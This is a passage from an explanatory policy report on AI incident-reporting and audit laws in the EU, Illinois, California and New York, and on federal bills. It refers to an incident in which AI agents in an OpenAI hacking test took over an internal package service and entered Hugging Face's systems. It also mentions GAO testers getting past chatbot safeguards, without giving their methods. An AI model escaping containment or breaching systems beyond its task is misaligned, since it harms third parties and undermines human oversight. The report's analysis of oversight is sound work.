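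OpenAI might also have had to report an earlier event. On July 5, it discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, the package service on its own network. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day reporting deadline was July 10, the day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. European officials would have been very unlikely to stop the test within a day, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down the chain of events. The AI Act's definition fits this event even less well, since the damage was confined to OpenAI.

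None of these rules covers the June 27 alert, because nothing that qualifies as an incident under them had happened yet. The code defines a "near miss", but companies have to report patterns of near misses only when those patterns appear connected to a serious incident. The authorities would therefore have received OpenAI's most useful warning only after the harm, if at all.

### Who has to admit auditors?

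Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, requires incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The law also makes Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Large developers must be audited every year, starting on January 1, 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the main terms. The auditor examines the models' risks and what the company does to reduce them. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report. According to Skadden, it must also keep the full report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterwards.

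Accounts of the Illinois law differ on how much of an audit outsiders will see. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says they will see redacted audit reports, which could tell them much more than a high-level summary. According to Crowell & Moring, the state can get the full report on request. A summary might mention that the auditor reviewed incident response but leave out that staff had misjudged an alert. A state official who never requested the full report would then know little more than the public.

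SB 315 requires a developer's safety framework to address the risks of using models internally. That gives an auditor a reason to examine the research network and tests like ExploitGym, which a company can leave out of an ordinary security audit.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and summarise how far those assessors were involved before a model's release. A company that barely used them could apparently comply by saying so.

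California legislators also introduced two bills about auditing in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI models, and would give developers that obtain a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. These bills could make auditors easier to find and trust, but in those versions neither would require a developer to give an auditor access.

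Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord of September 29, 2026, agreeing to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, even if a signatory breaks its promise by dismissing a critical auditor. The accord covers more of the country than Illinois's law and applies sooner, but Illinois's law makes it illegal for a developer to refuse an audit.

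### What public authorities have done

Most official action since the break-in has come from investigators using general powers. US states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. This may be the most useful step they have taken, because staff messages from June and July could otherwise be lost long before anyone has the authority to read them.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have been the original reason for it. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, which METR and Redwood Research could not. But a company can have poor control of its models without breaking any of the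 laws the FTC enforces.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the breach in September. Democrats take over the Senate's committees in January 2027, so they will largely decide whether anyone can use a committee's subpoena power to pursue it. Senator Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will chair the homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI's risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk (2026).

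Hassan had also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to examine AI platforms. In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They spent less than 12 hours on each, got past the safeguards on all four, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic said the tests were too few to be statistically significant and couldn't support comparisons between platforms, and the GAO agreed.

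The GAO could do this without the companies' help because anyone can use a chatbot. It could not have tested OpenAI's sandboxes the same way, since the public has no access to them. Covert testing can show whether a product's safeguards work, but an authority that wants to judge how a company contains an unreleased model needs a right of entry or the company's consent.

Two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, also featured in the debate after the incident. The Indian Express describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. On November 18 Hassan was still urging Congress to "quickly take up and pass legislation" on AI safety, which suggests that neither bill had become law. If Congress doesn't pass bills before its term ends in early January, they lapse and have to be reintroduced.

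### Should reporting and audits be compulsory?

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The Indian Express that he believed the break-in was unprecedented but couldn't know for sure, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. He wants to require companies to report containment failures as well as incidents. That would be a real change, because the containment requirement would have covered what happened on June 27.

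California's legislators gave a similar reason for SB 53. They found that some developers were not reporting enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. Mandatory reports would also let one office compare cases. In 2026, four developers had trouble with the same contractor, Irregular, but each could see only its own case. If an authority had received reports from even two of them, it might have told the others to check their connections.

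Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, complained that a corner shop must satisfy safety rules to sell him a hot sandwich, while OpenAI can run thousands of agents with "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". He exaggerated, since SB 53 already required OpenAI to publish a safety framework and follow it. But no state inspector had to approve the test environment, and even Illinois's audits won't amount to a licence.

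One weakness of compulsory reporting is that every deadline in these laws depends on what the company has learned, so a company that doesn't read its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic took months to find its earliest incidents, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal at least 72 days after the intrusion, but neither delay alone would show that a company had missed a deadline. A reporting law works properly only if companies are also required to look for incidents. The European code comes closest to this, because signatories have to keep track of information about serious incidents throughout a model's life.

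The most common objection to the state laws is duplication. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour deadline creates another state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. A developer could have to notify three states and the EU about the same event, with different deadlines and forms, while its engineers were still trying to contain it.

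Reporting itself seems to cost little, though. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. All three states also let federal rules replace some of their own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. In Illinois, this can include the audit requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits are likely to cost far more than reporting because they require skilled people and weeks of the company's time.

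Companies also worry that reports will leak trade secrets or help attackers. To address this, California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Both states will instead publish annual summaries of combined, anonymised incident information, California from January 2027 and New York from 2028. Only a few companies train models of this size, so the summaries might have to omit so much detail to keep them anonymous that outsiders would learn little about any company's control.

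The GAO's report suggests a better compromise. It described what the investigators achieved and how long they took, but withheld their prompts and methods. An authority could publish similar findings about an incident without revealing the exploit.

A more serious objection to audits is that they may come too early. Illinois expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no established standard covers how to contain a model during a hacking test. The first auditors will therefore have to rely heavily on general security standards or the company's own framework. A weak early standard might also last, because companies will have paid to meet it and auditors will have trained in it. But auditors can hardly learn to judge containment without examining real companies, and Illinois has given them more than a year to prepare.

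An audit can also turn into a document check. The Illinois Senate Democrats describe SB 315's audits as assessing compliance with the law, and a company could comply partly by writing good policies. Crowell & Moring describes auditors as examining risks and what the company does about them, which leaves room for practical tests. For example, an auditor could trigger a realistic alert on a Saturday, without warning the people on call, and time how long they took to stop the run.
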